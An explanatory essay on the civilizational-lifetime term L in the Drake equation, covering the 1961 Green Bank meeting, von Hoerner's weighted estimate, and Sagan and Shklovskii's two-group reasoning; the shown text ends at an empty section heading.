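# Civilizational lifetime in the Drake equation and the idea of technological adolescence

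## The Drake equation and its last term

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilizations in the Milky Way astronomers on Earth could detect. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 for a small meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It multiplies seven quantities, beginning with the rate at which stars form and ending with L, the average number of years a civilization is detectable, or can communicate, across interstellar distances. The scientists at the meeting found that their answer depended almost entirely on L, and in 1961 nuclear war was an obvious reason to fear that L might be short. Carl Sagan, one of the astronomers present, later wrote of a "technological adolescence", a period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it. Writers on human extinction, and more recently on artificial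 intelligence, have adopted this idea.

### Why Drake wrote it

Drake's interest in the number was practical. In the spring of 1960 he had pointed an 85-foot radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, toward Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, two nearby stars similar to the Sun, and listened for artificial signals. He called the search Project Ozma, and it found none. But the galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, and nobody knew whether a serious search should cover ten or ten million.

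In the summer of 1961 J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Drake to propose a meeting on the subject at Green Bank. Drake and Sobel (2010), in *The Origin of the Drake Equation*, describe what followed. Drake took on the agenda because there was no one else to do it, and he listed what a searcher would need to know. He tried to rank the topics by importance and could not. Then he noticed that they were independent of one another, and that multiplying them together would give the number of civilizations there are to find. On 1 November he wrote the result on a blackboard in front of about ten scientists, among them Sagan, the physicist Philip Morrison and the chemist Melvin Calvin, who won a Nobel Prize while the meeting was going on:

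N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy at present. The other symbols, with the values usually reported for the 1961 discussion, are these:

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| R | stars formed in the galaxy per year, on average | 1 |
| fp | fraction of those stars that have planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| ne | planets suited to life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 |
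| fl | fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | 1 |
| fi | fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence evolves | 1 |
| fc | fraction of intelligent species that become able and willing to communicate between stars | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | average number of years such a civilization remains detectable | 1,000 to 100,000,000 |

The equation set the meeting's schedule of "seven topics, seven sessions", as Drake wrote in *Reflections on the Equation* (2013). Critics have sometimes expected more of it. In *The Drake Equation at 60*, Gertz (2021) abandons or redefines every factor until only one remains, the fraction of technological life that is detectable by any means. He then concedes that neither the old equation nor his replacement can solve for N, which only a successful search might do. Drake would probably have agreed, since he thought nobody could give even a plausible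 value for L before finding other civilizations. The equation does correctly show how the unknowns combine.

### Rate times lifetime

The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilizations that arise in the galaxy each year. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) write this rate as Γ (gamma), which shortens the equation to N = Γ × L.

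A school that admits 100 pupils a year and keeps each for five years works the same way. For its first five years, pupils arrive and none leave. After that, 100 leave each year as 100 arrive, so the roll stays at 500, which is yearly admissions multiplied by years of attendance. This balance of arrivals and departures is called a steady state.

Civilizations presumably have different lifetimes, and *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, a set of UNLV astronomy lecture notes, extends the argument to cover this by grouping civilizations by lifetime. If the civilizations in a group arise at a rate of Rᵢ per year and each lasts Lᵢ years, their number grows for the first Lᵢ years to Rᵢ × Lᵢ and then stays constant, because civilizations die out as fast as new ones arise. Adding up the groups gives N = Σ RᵢLᵢ. If L is the mean lifetime of all the civilizations that arise, so that L = Σ RᵢLᵢ / Σ Rᵢ,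 then N equals Γ × L exactly, however unequal the lifetimes are.

Because L is a mean, a small long-lived minority can determine its value almost alone. If 80 of the school's 100 new pupils leave after one year and the other 20 stay for six, the average attendance is (80 × 1 + 20 × 6) / 100, or two years, and the school has 200 pupils. The long-stayers account for 120 of them, although they made up only a fifth of the intake. The two-group estimate that Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii later made depends on this effect.

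Balbi and Ćirković also rewrite the equation to make the role of time easier to see. In their version, N is the total number of civilizations that have ever arisen, multiplied by L and divided by the age of the galaxy, about ten billion years. If one civilization had arisen every year over that period and each had lasted 10,000 years, 10,000 would exist now and the other 9,999,990,000 would be gone.

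All this assumes that civilizations arise at a constant rate. Balbi and Ćirković doubt this, since planets fit for life have not formed at an even pace through the galaxy's history. The assumption introduces little error if civilizations last for thousands or even millions of years, because the galaxy changes slowly over such spans. It fails for lifetimes of billions of years, because the number of civilizations will not have had time to level off.

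### How the group arrived at N = L

The lowest values in the table for the first six factors give 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02, or one new civilization every fifty years. The highest values give 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.5, or one every two years. Multiplying the lower rate by the lowest L, 1,000 years, gives an N of 20, and multiplying the higher rate by the highest L, 100,000,000 years, gives 50,000,000.

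Drake and Sobel recall that the product of the first six factors was "roughly" 1. The figures above give a product between 0.02 and 0.5, but this discrepancy matters little beside the uncertainty in L. The range for the six factors together spans a factor of 25, whereas the range for L spans a factor of 100,000, so narrowing the estimate meant narrowing L. With a rate of about one civilization per year, the number of civilizations equals their average lifetime in years, so the group concluded that the galaxy held between 1,000 and 100,000,000 of them. (The two are equal only numerically, because the rate is near one per year and lifetimes are measured in years.) Drake's own first figure for L was 10,000 years, according to *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L* (2015), a chapter in a history of the equation.

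The two ends of the range implied very different searches for a radio astronomer. With 100,000,000 civilizations, about one star in a thousand has one, and an observer could feasibly check a thousand stars. With 1,000 civilizations, it is one star in a hundred million. L also affects whether civilizations could exchange messages. The UNLV notes treat the galaxy as a flat disk 50,000 light years in radius, set N equal to L, and spread the civilizations evenly across it. Neighbours are then about 100 light years apart if L is a million years, and about 10,000 light years apart if L is 100 years. In the second case, a reply would arrive about 20,000 years after the original message was sent, long after the sender's civilization had ended.

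N = L is less reliable than its fame suggests because it depends on setting fl and fi to 1, which assumes that life appears on every suitable planet and always leads to intelligence. The UNLV notes make the same choice and warn that several of the factors may be too high by orders of magnitude. If life took hold on only one suitable planet in a million, an L of 10,000 years would give an N of about 0.01 and, most probably, an empty galaxy. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought fi was tiny, because only one of the billions of species that have lived on Earth developed high intelligence. Drake replied that some species has to be first, and that it will wonder at being alone even if others would have followed given enough time. His reply shows that intelligence need not be very rare just because only one species has developed it so far. But it gives no reason to put fi near 1, and a record from one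 planet can hardly settle the matter.

### Years of what?

Writers on the equation have used L for at least four spans of time. One is the period in which a society deliberately transmits. Balbi and Ćirković report that the usual working definition is the average length of the "communication phase", which fits an fc that requires a society to be willing as well as able to communicate. A broader definition covers every year in which outsiders could detect the society, including through unintended signals such as stray television and military radar. Kellermann's memoir of his fellow radio astronomer, *Frank D. Drake* (2024), defines L as "the mean lifetime of the technology", which would include centuries in which an advanced society was silent. Many readers take L to be the time until extinction, which can be longer still, because a society could lose its radio telescopes in a collapse and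 go on farming for a hundred thousand years.

Drake himself moved between these meanings. In his account with Sobel, he lists L as the length of time a civilization "remains detectable", but a few paragraphs later N depends on how long such civilizations "could survive".

A civilization can survive for much longer than it remains detectable. For example, a society might leak radio into space for 150 years, then switch to cables and weak local transmitters and survive for another million years. If one such society arose every year, about a million would exist at any time, but only 150 would be detectable by their leakage. An astronomer who established that figure of 150 and took L to mean survival would conclude that civilizations die within two centuries of inventing radio, which would be wrong by a factor of more than 6,000. Conversely, an astronomer who had good reason to expect million-year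 survival and used that number for L would predict a million detectable societies instead of 150.

Drake observed in 2013 that Earth was already on a "path to undetectability", because cable television, satellite-to-home broadcasting and mobile phones radiate far less into space than the systems they replace. He hoped that old civilizations might compensate by deliberately sending powerful signals, out of altruism toward newcomers. That would increase L, if L means how long a civilization is detectable, without making the civilization last longer.

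Signs of a civilization can also outlast it, as the pyramids have outlasted the pharaohs. Balbi and Ćirković work with technosignatures, which are remotely detectable signs of technology, whether or not anyone intended them as a message. They stress that how long a technosignature lasts is almost entirely separable from the age of the civilization that produced it. A large enough structure in space might remain visible for ages after its builders died out, so L could be high even if every civilization died out early. An estimate of detectable years therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on years of survival without further assumptions about how societies use their technology.

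### The silence and the single case

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between estimates that civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, according to a much-repeated story, asked in 1950, "Where is everybody?" Perhaps civilizations rarely arise or rarely last. They may also stay home and send no signals, or astronomers may not have searched enough. Kellermann reports that some researchers have wondered whether half a century of failed searches implies a short L, through nuclear or environmental self-destruction or pandemic disease. Drake maintained until the end of his life that the galaxy probably contains thousands of advanced civilizations and that nobody had yet looked long enough or hard enough. Failed searches alone are not enough to show that L is short, because they are evidence about N, which is the product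 of L and the equation's other terms. If civilizations hardly ever arise, N will be low even if every one of them lasts a billion years.

Astronomers have made progress on the early factors. In 1961, Drake recalled, they knew only the rate of star formation with any accuracy; by 2013 they had found thousands of planetary systems and could say that a very large fraction of stars have planets. They have not made similar progress on L, because the only civilization they can study is our own, which has not ended. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, since the record gives only a minimum survival time. From a century or so of human radio, Drake inferred that "the minimum value of L is about 100 years". That inference is too strong, because a century of radio sets a minimum only for humanity, while L is an average over all civilizations,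 most of which might have failed sooner.

An estimate of L must therefore come from outside astronomy, and the nearest source is a judgement about how long humanity will last. The Green Bank group already reasoned this way. They thought that technical civilizations might last only a few hundred years, or hundreds of millions if they avoided destroying themselves by war or exhausting their resources. Morrison, who attended, had worked on the atomic bomb. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, closed the meeting with a toast: "To the value of L. May it prove to be a very large ..."

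Drake later asked audiences at his public lectures to make this judgement by writing their own estimates of L on scraps of paper, and he had someone work out the mean. Many wrote about 100 years, expecting humanity to destroy itself soon. Some wrote about 2,000, roughly the length of good recorded history, and a few wrote billions. He noticed that the share of very low answers rose and fell with the political state of the world, which can have no bearing on how long civilizations last around other stars. He also liked to show how much a single high answer can raise the mean. If 90 people in 100 say 100 years, nine say 2,000 and one says a billion, the mean is about ten million years, nearly all of it due to the one answer of a billion. This is the mean of a hundred opinions about one unknown number. Reading it as an average lifetime requires assuming that the lifetimes of real civilizations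 occur in the same proportions as the audience's guesses. The German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, who published one of the earliest numerical averages for L, had to choose such proportions himself.

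## The first estimates of L, 1960 to 1963

Von Hoerner was an astrophysicist at Heidelberg who had studied how stars form, and in 1962 he joined the observatory at Green Bank. His article *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations* appeared in *Science* on 8 December 1961, five weeks after Drake wrote his equation on the blackboard. To estimate how far away the nearest civilization was likely to be, von Hoerner needed an average lifetime. He listed the ways a technical civilization might end, guessed a duration and a probability for each, and took the weighted average.

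### Von Hoerner's weighted average

His list had five entries, one of which allowed for civilizations that face no limit at all. The last column here multiplies each duration by its probability:

| How the technical phase ends | Average duration (years) | Probability | Contribution to L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 30 | 0.60 | 18 |
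| Physical or mental degeneration | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 10,000 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| No limit | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6,523 years, which von Hoerner rounded to 6,500.

On these figures, 65 percent of civilizations destroy themselves quickly, and more than half of all civilizations last only about 30 years. Yet self-destruction contributes just 23 years to the average lifetime. Degeneration, which von Hoerner expected in fewer than one case in six, accounts for 69 percent of the average, and loss of interest accounts for nearly all the rest.

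Changing the entries one at a time shows that the timing of a war has little effect on the average. If civilizations that wipe out their higher life last 300 years instead of 30, the average rises by only 162 years, to 6,685. If degeneration takes 15,000 years instead of 30,000, the average falls to 4,273. The probability of self-destruction has a larger but still moderate effect. If no civilization destroyed itself, and degeneration and loss of interest kept their relative odds, the average would be about 18,600 years, less than three times von Hoerner's figure.

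His choice of zero percent for "no limit" has a much greater effect. Suppose one civilization in a hundred lasts 100 million years, the top of the Green Bank range, and the share that destroy their higher life drops from 60 to 59 percent. The average is then slightly over a million years, about 150 times his estimate. Von Hoerner's L is short mainly because he ruled out very long lives, and less because he expected so many early deaths.

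### Why technology should threaten its makers

Von Hoerner based his pessimism on an argument about motives. In a passage reprinted in Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX*, he wrote that science and technology owe their progress largely to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life". If a civilization does not control these drives in time, he argued, the first tends to lead to total destruction and the second to biological or mental degeneration. He assumed that a state of mind not too different from ours would develop in many places, and he expected it to be short-lived.

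Von Hoerner's argument has some force because it gives a reason why the danger should be common. If rivalry and the wish for comfort usually lead a species to develop radio telescopes, then the civilizations astronomers might hear from are those with these drives. A more placid species might be safer, but it would be less likely to build a transmitter. However, von Hoerner had only humans to generalize from, and he granted that these drives did not fully explain even their development. Curiosity presumably contributed too.

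The argument also does not support the zero in his table. If the drives destroy only civilizations that fail to control them in time, others may survive. Von Hoerner held that these too must disappear eventually, and in a later paper he wrote that "nothing lasts forever". That is probably true, but a civilization that lasted 100 million years before disappearing would be enough to invalidate his average.

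Von Hoerner included loss of interest because he thought that the present dominance of science and technology was only one of many possible states of mind, and that other interests, which nobody can now predict, would replace it. A society that gave up radio astronomy might flourish for a very long time, but it would drop out of his count because only technical civilizations can communicate by technical means. A fifth of the endings in his table therefore need not be deaths, and his 6,500 years is the average length of the communicating phase, not the time until extinction.

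### Repeated civilizations and the age of the sender

Von Hoerner suggested that if the destruction of a civilization spares the lower forms of life, evolution may produce another intelligent species after some hundreds of millions of years. That species would develop its own technology and face its own crisis. By his probabilities, only one ending in twenty destroys all life on the planet, so intelligent life could evolve again on most planets. He estimated that a habitable planet produces an average of four technical civilizations over its lifetime.

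Such repetition raises the number of civilizations without making any of them last longer. The Drake equation has no obvious place for it, because fi is a fraction and cannot exceed 1. In the shorter form N = Γ × L, it makes Γ four times larger.

Von Hoerner concluded that about one star in three million has a technical civilization at any given time, and that neighbouring civilizations are about 1,000 light years apart. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars would then have about 33,000 civilizations. If L is 6,500 years, about five new ones must arise each year to keep the number steady, which is not far from the Green Bank group's rate of one a year. A message and its reply would take 2,000 years, so a civilization with the average lifetime could complete three exchanges and one that lasted 30 years could not complete any.

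He then estimated that a civilization we made contact with would have an expected age of about 12,000 years. This is nearly twice the average lifetime because long-lived civilizations make up most of those that exist at any given moment. Civilizations that destroy themselves are the majority of all that arise, but they are gone so soon that they make up only about one in 280 of those in existence. Of the others, 69 percent will degenerate after 30,000 years and 31 percent will lose interest after 10,000. On average, the civilizations in each group are halfway through their lifetimes, so the expected age is 0.69 × 15,000 + 0.31 × 5,000, or roughly 11,900 years.

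Two of his other results follow from the same inputs. He gave a 0.5 percent chance that the sender would be at our stage of development, which is close to 30 years out of 6,500. He also gave a 75 percent chance that the sender would not be the first civilization on its planet, as expected if each planet has four civilizations in all.

A listener on Earth would thus almost certainly hear from a society that had survived the period in which most others perish. *Time* magazine titled its report on the article "Advice from Space". A message from such a society would prove that survival is possible, but it would be little evidence of how often civilizations survive, because the ones that failed could not have sent it.

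Von Hoerner's senders are older than we are but younger than those other early writers imagined. A civilization 12,000 years old would have begun at about the time humans were taking up farming. In a lecture to the Philosophical Society of Washington, which appears in PSW Science's *The 1,496th Meeting of the Society*, the speaker proposed that a far more capable civilization exists near some star like the Sun and has probably waited "for a long time" for science to develop here. Such a civilization might need to last for millions of years.

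### Bracewell on distance

Ronald Bracewell, an Australian radio astronomer at Stanford University, addressed the problem of distance in *Nature* in 1960, a year before von Hoerner's article. Centauri Dreams' *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (2026) describes his earlier work on wartime radar and at an Australian government radio laboratory. Bracewell suggested that a distant advanced society might do better to send a machine than a radio beam. In June 1960, the N.Z. Press Association's newspaper report *Astronomer Thinks Message Waiting* described his idea that a satellite from another civilization might already be orbiting the Sun, carrying a recorded message that a radio signal could trigger. The message might include a television picture of the constellation it had come from.

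The shorter civilizations' lifetimes are, the fewer exist at once and the farther apart they are. Over distances small compared with the galaxy, the typical gap between neighbours grows as the cube root of the reduction in L, so cutting lifetimes to an eighth doubles the gap. The number of stars within that gap grows much faster. Lemarchand (2010), in *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia*, puts about 40 million stars within 1,000 light years of the Sun. A society trying to reach a neighbour at that distance by radio would have to choose among those stars and keep transmitting, in the hope that somebody was listening during a window that might last a few decades.

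A probe in orbit can wait for listeners to appear. It may even outlast its makers, and then its own endurance matters more than the lifetime of their society. But the scheme is difficult if civilizations are as short-lived as von Hoerner thought. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 10,000 years to travel 1,000 light years, which is longer than his average civilization lasts, and its makers must choose among 40 million stars within that distance. At 100 light years, the journey takes 1,000 years and, at the same density, there are about 40,000 stars. Bracewell's probes are therefore more plausible for civilizations that last long enough to have neighbours fairly close by.

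### What the Green Bank participants thought

Pearman organized the Green Bank meeting and wrote an account of it. Discover's *The Order of the Dolphin* describes him as a ballistics expert given the job by the Space Science Board, a branch of the National Academy of Sciences. daviddarling.info's *Green Bank Observatory* quotes his statement of the meeting's aims, which included "to attempt an estimate of their number", meaning the number of other societies in the galaxy. His account, *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life and Interstellar Communication: An Informal Discussion*, appeared in 1963 in *Interstellar Communication*, a collection edited by the astrophysicist A. G. W. Cameron that also reprinted von Hoerner's article. Ponnamperuma and Cameron (1974), in a new book also titled *Interstellar Communication*, credited the 1963 collection with bringing the Green Bank discussions to interested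 readers.

The Green Bank participants had thought that a technical civilization might last either a few hundred years or hundreds of millions. Von Hoerner's average comes almost entirely from lifetimes between those two figures. He agreed with the group that many civilizations would fail early. The group thought that those that survived might have very little left to fear, but von Hoerner thought they would decline or turn to other things within tens of thousands of years.

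His 6,500 years is nevertheless close to Drake's own first figure of 10,000. This agreement should not reassure anyone, because people who disagree completely about what happens to civilizations can arrive at the same L. A mean of 10,000 years could describe a galaxy in which nearly every civilization lasts about that long, or one in which nearly all die within decades and one in ten thousand lasts for 100 million years.

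### The arms race as evidence

The Soviet astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian remarked in 1971 that astronomers did not have a single example of the lifetime of a technical civilization. Von Hoerner defended reasoning from the human case in a 1979 interview with the magazine Cosmic Search. With one case to go on, he said, the assumption that we are average has the best chance of being right, but "we have not the slightest idea of how wrong it is". Half a century after Green Bank, Lemarchand still relied on this assumption under its usual name, the principle of mediocrity.

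The principle has a further problem when applied to lifetimes, which von Hoerner's remark about error does not cover. Astronomers who assume that the Sun is an average star can measure it, but they cannot measure how long humanity will last, so they would have to estimate humanity's lifetime before using it as the average.

The nuclear arms race largely filled that gap. On 30 October 1961, two days before Drake presented his equation, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. The historian Rebecca Charbonneau, quoted in Universe Today, argues that the atom bomb changed how scientists thought about L because they had to consider the end of the whole species for the first time, whereas earlier generations had thought of the fall of Rome.

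The bomb showed that one technical society had acquired the means to ruin itself within a few decades of acquiring radio telescopes. The physics behind both is the same everywhere, so they may well arrive close together on other planets too. But we can't infer from the existence of a weapon how often its owners will use it to destroy themselves.

By the end of 1961 humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for sixteen years. If the chance of destruction were one in thirty every year, which gives an average of 30 years before destruction, a civilization would have a 58 percent chance of surviving its first sixteen. The record up to then therefore fit von Hoerner's guess almost as well as it fit no danger at all. By 2026 humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and at one chance in thirty only about 6 percent of civilizations would last that long. This is evidence against his 30-year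 figure as a description of our own risk. It is much weaker evidence against his claim that most civilizations fail, because he expected 35 in a hundred to avoid self-destruction, and only a civilization that has survived 81 years can look back on them.

The arms race had no bearing on the durations that make up nearly all of von Hoerner's average. Nobody in 1961 had grounds for thinking that degeneration takes 30,000 years rather than 3,000 or three million. *Time* credited von Hoerner with "intricate mathematical logic" in his treatment of how common habitable planets are, but no comparable reasoning was available for lifetimes. The chapter *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L* observes that L is almost certainly the product of many other variables. Von Hoerner's table usefully lists some of them separately, so anyone who disagrees with one can change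 it and see how the average changes. Sagan disagreed about the zero, and in his own estimate, published in 1963, he allowed that a small fraction of civilizations might last for geological ages.

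## Shklovskii and Sagan on short-lived and long-lived civilizations, 1962 to 1985

Sagan presented his estimate to the American Rocket Society in Los Angeles in November 1962. His talk was about interstellar travel, and he needed to know how many civilizations there might be to visit. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, cited von Hoerner's "very pessimistic estimates" as one reason for publishing. He allowed for the very long-lived civilizations that von Hoerner had ruled out, and his estimate of the average lifetime was about 1,500 times as long as von Hoerner's.

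### A century or a hundred million years

In Drake's equation, Sagan set the rate of star formation at ten per year, because the galaxy has about a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old. He set fp, ne and fl to 1, and fi and fc to 0.1 each. The first six factors multiply to 0.1, so one new communicating civilization arises every ten years and N = 0.1 × L.

Sagan considered two extremes for L. A civilization might destroy itself within a century of becoming able to communicate, or it might learn to "live with itself" and last for more than 100 million years. He guessed that "at least a few per cent" avoid self-destruction, stay interested in communicating and escape natural catastrophe. Averaging over all civilizations, he took L to be about 10 million years. That makes N about a million, or one civilization for every 100,000 stars. In a two-group estimate like this one,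 most civilizations end soon after inventing radio and a small fraction last extremely long.

Sagan's reasons for thinking that a long-lived society could keep going all concern natural threats. It would control its own heredity, which would prevent the biological decline on von Hoerner's list. It could also cope with earthquakes and rising mountains, and perhaps even with the death of its sun. Sagan's estimate depends on his claim that a society that survives its first century "will be unlikely to destroy itself afterwards", but he gave no reason for this claim.

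The hazard rate, the chance that a civilization ends in a given period if it has survived until then, shows how large the assumption is. If 3 percent of civilizations survive their first century, the hazard in that century averages about 3.4 percent a year. For the survivors to last another 100 million years on average, it must then fall to one in 100 million a year, more than three million times lower. If it fell only to one in 10,000 a year, still a large drop, the survivors would last another 10,000 years or so on average, L would be about 330 years, and the galaxy would have about 33 civilizations instead of a million.

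Sagan also saw that L might depend on N. A society surrounded by flourishing neighbours would have less reason to stop communicating, and von Hoerner had suggested that the first messages between civilizations would include advice on avoiding self-destruction. The same galaxy could therefore settle at quite different values of N, and Drake's equation alone cannot predict which. Suppose civilizations last 100 years if they hear from nobody and 10 million years if they get help. With Sagan's birth rate, a galaxy of ten civilizations would stay at about ten, because they would be too far apart for help to arrive in time, while a galaxy that somehow reached a million would stay at a million.

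The paper's most adventurous conclusion also depends on L. Sagan thought it statistically likely that travellers from other civilizations had visited Earth at least once in historical times. If a million civilizations each launch one starship a year toward a different star, the average star among a hundred billion gets a visit every 100,000 years, and he expected travellers to favour planets with intelligent life. He warned that legends and ancient writings would be poor proof of such a visit. The frequency of visits is proportional to N, so if L is a thousand times shorter, visits are a thousand times rarer.

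### One book by two authors

Shklovskii was a leading Soviet astrophysicist by then. Sonoma State University's *Iosif Samuilovich Shklovskii* describes how he studied the temperature of the Sun's outer atmosphere and founded the radio astronomy department at Moscow's Shternberg Institute. In 1959 he had suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that the Martian moon Phobos might be hollow and artificial. His popular book *Вселенная, жизнь, разум* ("Universe, Life, Mind") came out in 1962 and went through six Soviet editions. The preface to his memoir *Эшелон* quotes him saying he was especially proud of the Braille edition, which filled four thick volumes.

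Sagan added so much material to the American edition that it appeared in 1966 as a joint work, *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. An inverted triangle marks the start of each passage by Sagan and an upright one marks its end, while Shklovskii's text is unmarked. Readers can therefore tell who wrote each passage, even where the writer changes from one sentence to the next, and the two men could disagree without having to compromise.

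Shklovskii and Sagan were fairly close on the number of civilizations. Babelio, a French website for readers, reproduces a passage in which Sagan calls the two of them "cautious optimists". He estimates that there are between 50,000 and one million civilizations substantially more advanced than ours, with a few hundred to about 1,000 light years between neighbours. If N is a tenth of L, that range implies an average lifetime of 500,000 to 10 million years. Von Hoerner's figure of 6,500 years would give 650 civilizations.

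Sagan's optimism had a practical purpose. He wrote that a serious effort to make contact might be worthwhile if there were civilizations within 10 or 20 light years or much more advanced ones farther away, but hardly so if the nearest were thousands of light years away and no more advanced than we are. Long lifetimes make both favourable cases more likely, because the nearest civilizations would be closer and would have had more time to advance. Shermer, in *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, quotes Sagan describing his estimate of 10 million years as an average over all technical civilizations, "both short-lived and long-lived".

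In the September 1965 issue of *Soviet Life*, Shklovskii wrote that a developing civilization faces profound crises and that one of them may well prove fatal. He listed thermonuclear war or some other discovery with uncontrollable consequences; genetic danger; the overproduction of information; the limits of the individual brain, which might force people into ever narrower specialties and lead to degeneration; and a crisis brought on by the creation of artificial intelligent beings. In the same years, he and Sagan thought the galaxy might hold hundreds of thousands of civilizations. These views are compatible if the few civilizations that survive such crises last long enough.

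### The two-group estimate in full

Sagan set out the arithmetic most clearly in his chapter of Ponnamperuma and Cameron's 1974 collection, which grew out of lectures at NASA's Ames Research Center in the summer of 1970. His inputs had changed since 1963, but his results had not:

| | 1963 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | 10 | 10 |
| fp, ne and fl | 1 each | 1 each |
| fi, intelligence | 0.1 | 1 |
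| fc, communicating technology | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| New civilizations per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share that last very long | at least a few percent | 1 percent |
| How long those last | over 100 million years | 1 billion years |
| L | 10 million years | 10 million years |
| N | 1 million | 1 million |

In 1963 Sagan had kept fi low because only one group of animals on Earth had developed both intelligence and hands, and only recently. By 1974 he thought that intelligence was bound to evolve given enough time. He also lowered fc to one in a hundred, because many accidents had gone into producing our technology. He complained that history was little help in estimating fc, since European civilization had destroyed much of the record of other societies. The increase in fi and the decrease in fc cancel exactly. Sagan was not necessarily aiming for a million, since all his inputs were round guesses,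 but the cancellation is a reason not to treat the repeated answer as confirmation.

In the pessimistic one of Sagan's two cases, which he thought was perhaps also the realistic one, civilizations last about ten years after they become able to communicate. N is then 0.1 × 10, or 1, and Sagan took the one civilization to be our own, though an average of one allows for none or two at times. In that case, a large search for signals would be, in his words, a "monumental waste of time and funds".

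In the optimistic case 1 percent of civilizations last a billion years. Sagan did not specify what happens to the rest. If they last ten years, as in his pessimistic case, the average is

L = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 9.9 + 10,000,000

or about 10 million years, and N is about a million. The 99 percent that fail contribute less than ten years to the average. They also make up almost none of the population. One civilization arises every decade, and all but one in a hundred of them are gone a decade later. A long-lived one arises only every thousand years, but in a billion years a million of them accumulate. At any moment the galaxy contains about a million survivors and, on average, one civilization that is about to fail.

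The share of survivors therefore determines the answer almost alone. This table keeps Sagan's birth rate and his two lifetimes and changes only that share:

| Share lasting a billion years | L (years) | N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 20 | 2 |
| none | 10 | 1 |

If the short-lived civilizations last a century instead of a decade, L rises by only about 90 years and the first row hardly changes. The estimate depends on the share of survivors multiplied by their billion-year lifetime, so cutting that lifetime to 100 million years has the same effect as cutting the share to one in a thousand.

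Sagan gave no evidence for the 1 percent. He introduced it as "some small fraction, say 1 percent", and he called the whole discussion "purely speculative". For other factors, he cited laboratory experiments in which simple gases yielded the building blocks of life, and Peter van de Kamp's measurements of a wobble in the motion of Barnard's star, which van de Kamp attributed to planets. Later astronomers tested that claim and could not confirm the planets, but nobody could test the 1 percent without finding the civilizations it referred to.

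In Sagan's optimistic galaxy, 99 percent of civilizations last ten years and the rest last a billion, so none lasts close to the average of 10 million. That value of L would also be a badly misleading forecast for humanity, because a galaxy can contain many civilizations even if each new one has very poor odds of lasting.

Sagan's description of the survivors makes the forecast even less applicable to us. He imagined that they learn to handle their social and political problems before they become able to communicate. They might never build weapons of mass destruction, or might build them in a way that poses no threat. He acknowledged that this is "a very different situation from our own". In 1963 he had also considered that humanity might settle its conflicts for good after developing the bomb, and then last for geological ages. The 1974 survivors never have to do this, so even if Sagan was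 right about the 1 percent, we could not use that figure to estimate the chances of a society that already has nuclear weapons and unsolved political problems. The figure would still matter for a radio search, which only requires that some other civilization has survived.

### The meetings at Byurakan

Soviet astronomers held their own conference on the subject in 1964, at the Byurakan observatory in Armenia. Nikolai Kardashev, a young former student of Shklovskii's, initiated it. The stated aim was to find ways of communicating with a civilization more advanced than Earth's. Kardashev's contribution, which attracted the most attention, ranked civilizations by the power at their disposal. In Sagan's later summary, a Type I civilization has about as much power as humanity, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses that of its galaxy.

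L also matters in Kardashev's scheme because a civilization that lasts has time to grow. Sagan calculated that if humanity's energy use kept rising at its past rate, it would reach Type II in about 2,000 years. That is a hundred-trillion-fold increase, but it requires growth of only about 1.6 percent a year. Sagan granted that it might take hundreds of thousands of years, which is still a tiny part of a billion-year lifetime. If long-lived civilizations usually keep growing, most of Sagan's million civilizations should have passed that stage long ago, and astronomers might detect what they built even if they sent no message. Kardashev proposed looking for such signs and suggested that a radio source called CTA-102 might be one. It turned out to be a quasar, the bright core of a distant galaxy.

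The Soviet and American academies of sciences jointly held the second Byurakan conference from 5 to 11 September 1971. Sagan, Drake, Morrison, Kardashev and Shklovskii were among the organizers, and von Hoerner attended. The historian William McNeill, the archaeologist Kent Flannery and the anthropologist Richard Lee also attended, and could speak about human societies with more authority than the astronomers.

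The meeting made little progress on L. Ambartsumian remarked that year that astronomers had no example of a technical civilization's lifetime, and Sagan made much the same point at the conference. The participants did agree to recommend searching a few hundred nearby stars for signals and for astroengineering, meaning construction on the scale of planets or stars. They also recommended looking for powerful sources in neighbouring galaxies and building much larger telescopes.

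Even by Sagan's optimistic estimate, the recommended search of nearby stars was unlikely to find a civilization. If one star in 100,000 has an advanced civilization, a search of 300 stars has only about a 0.3 percent chance of including one, so finding nothing would be almost no evidence against a million civilizations in the galaxy. A search for Type III civilizations is a better test because one observation can cover a whole galaxy, but it can detect only civilizations that have grown enormously.

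### Why Shklovskii changed his mind

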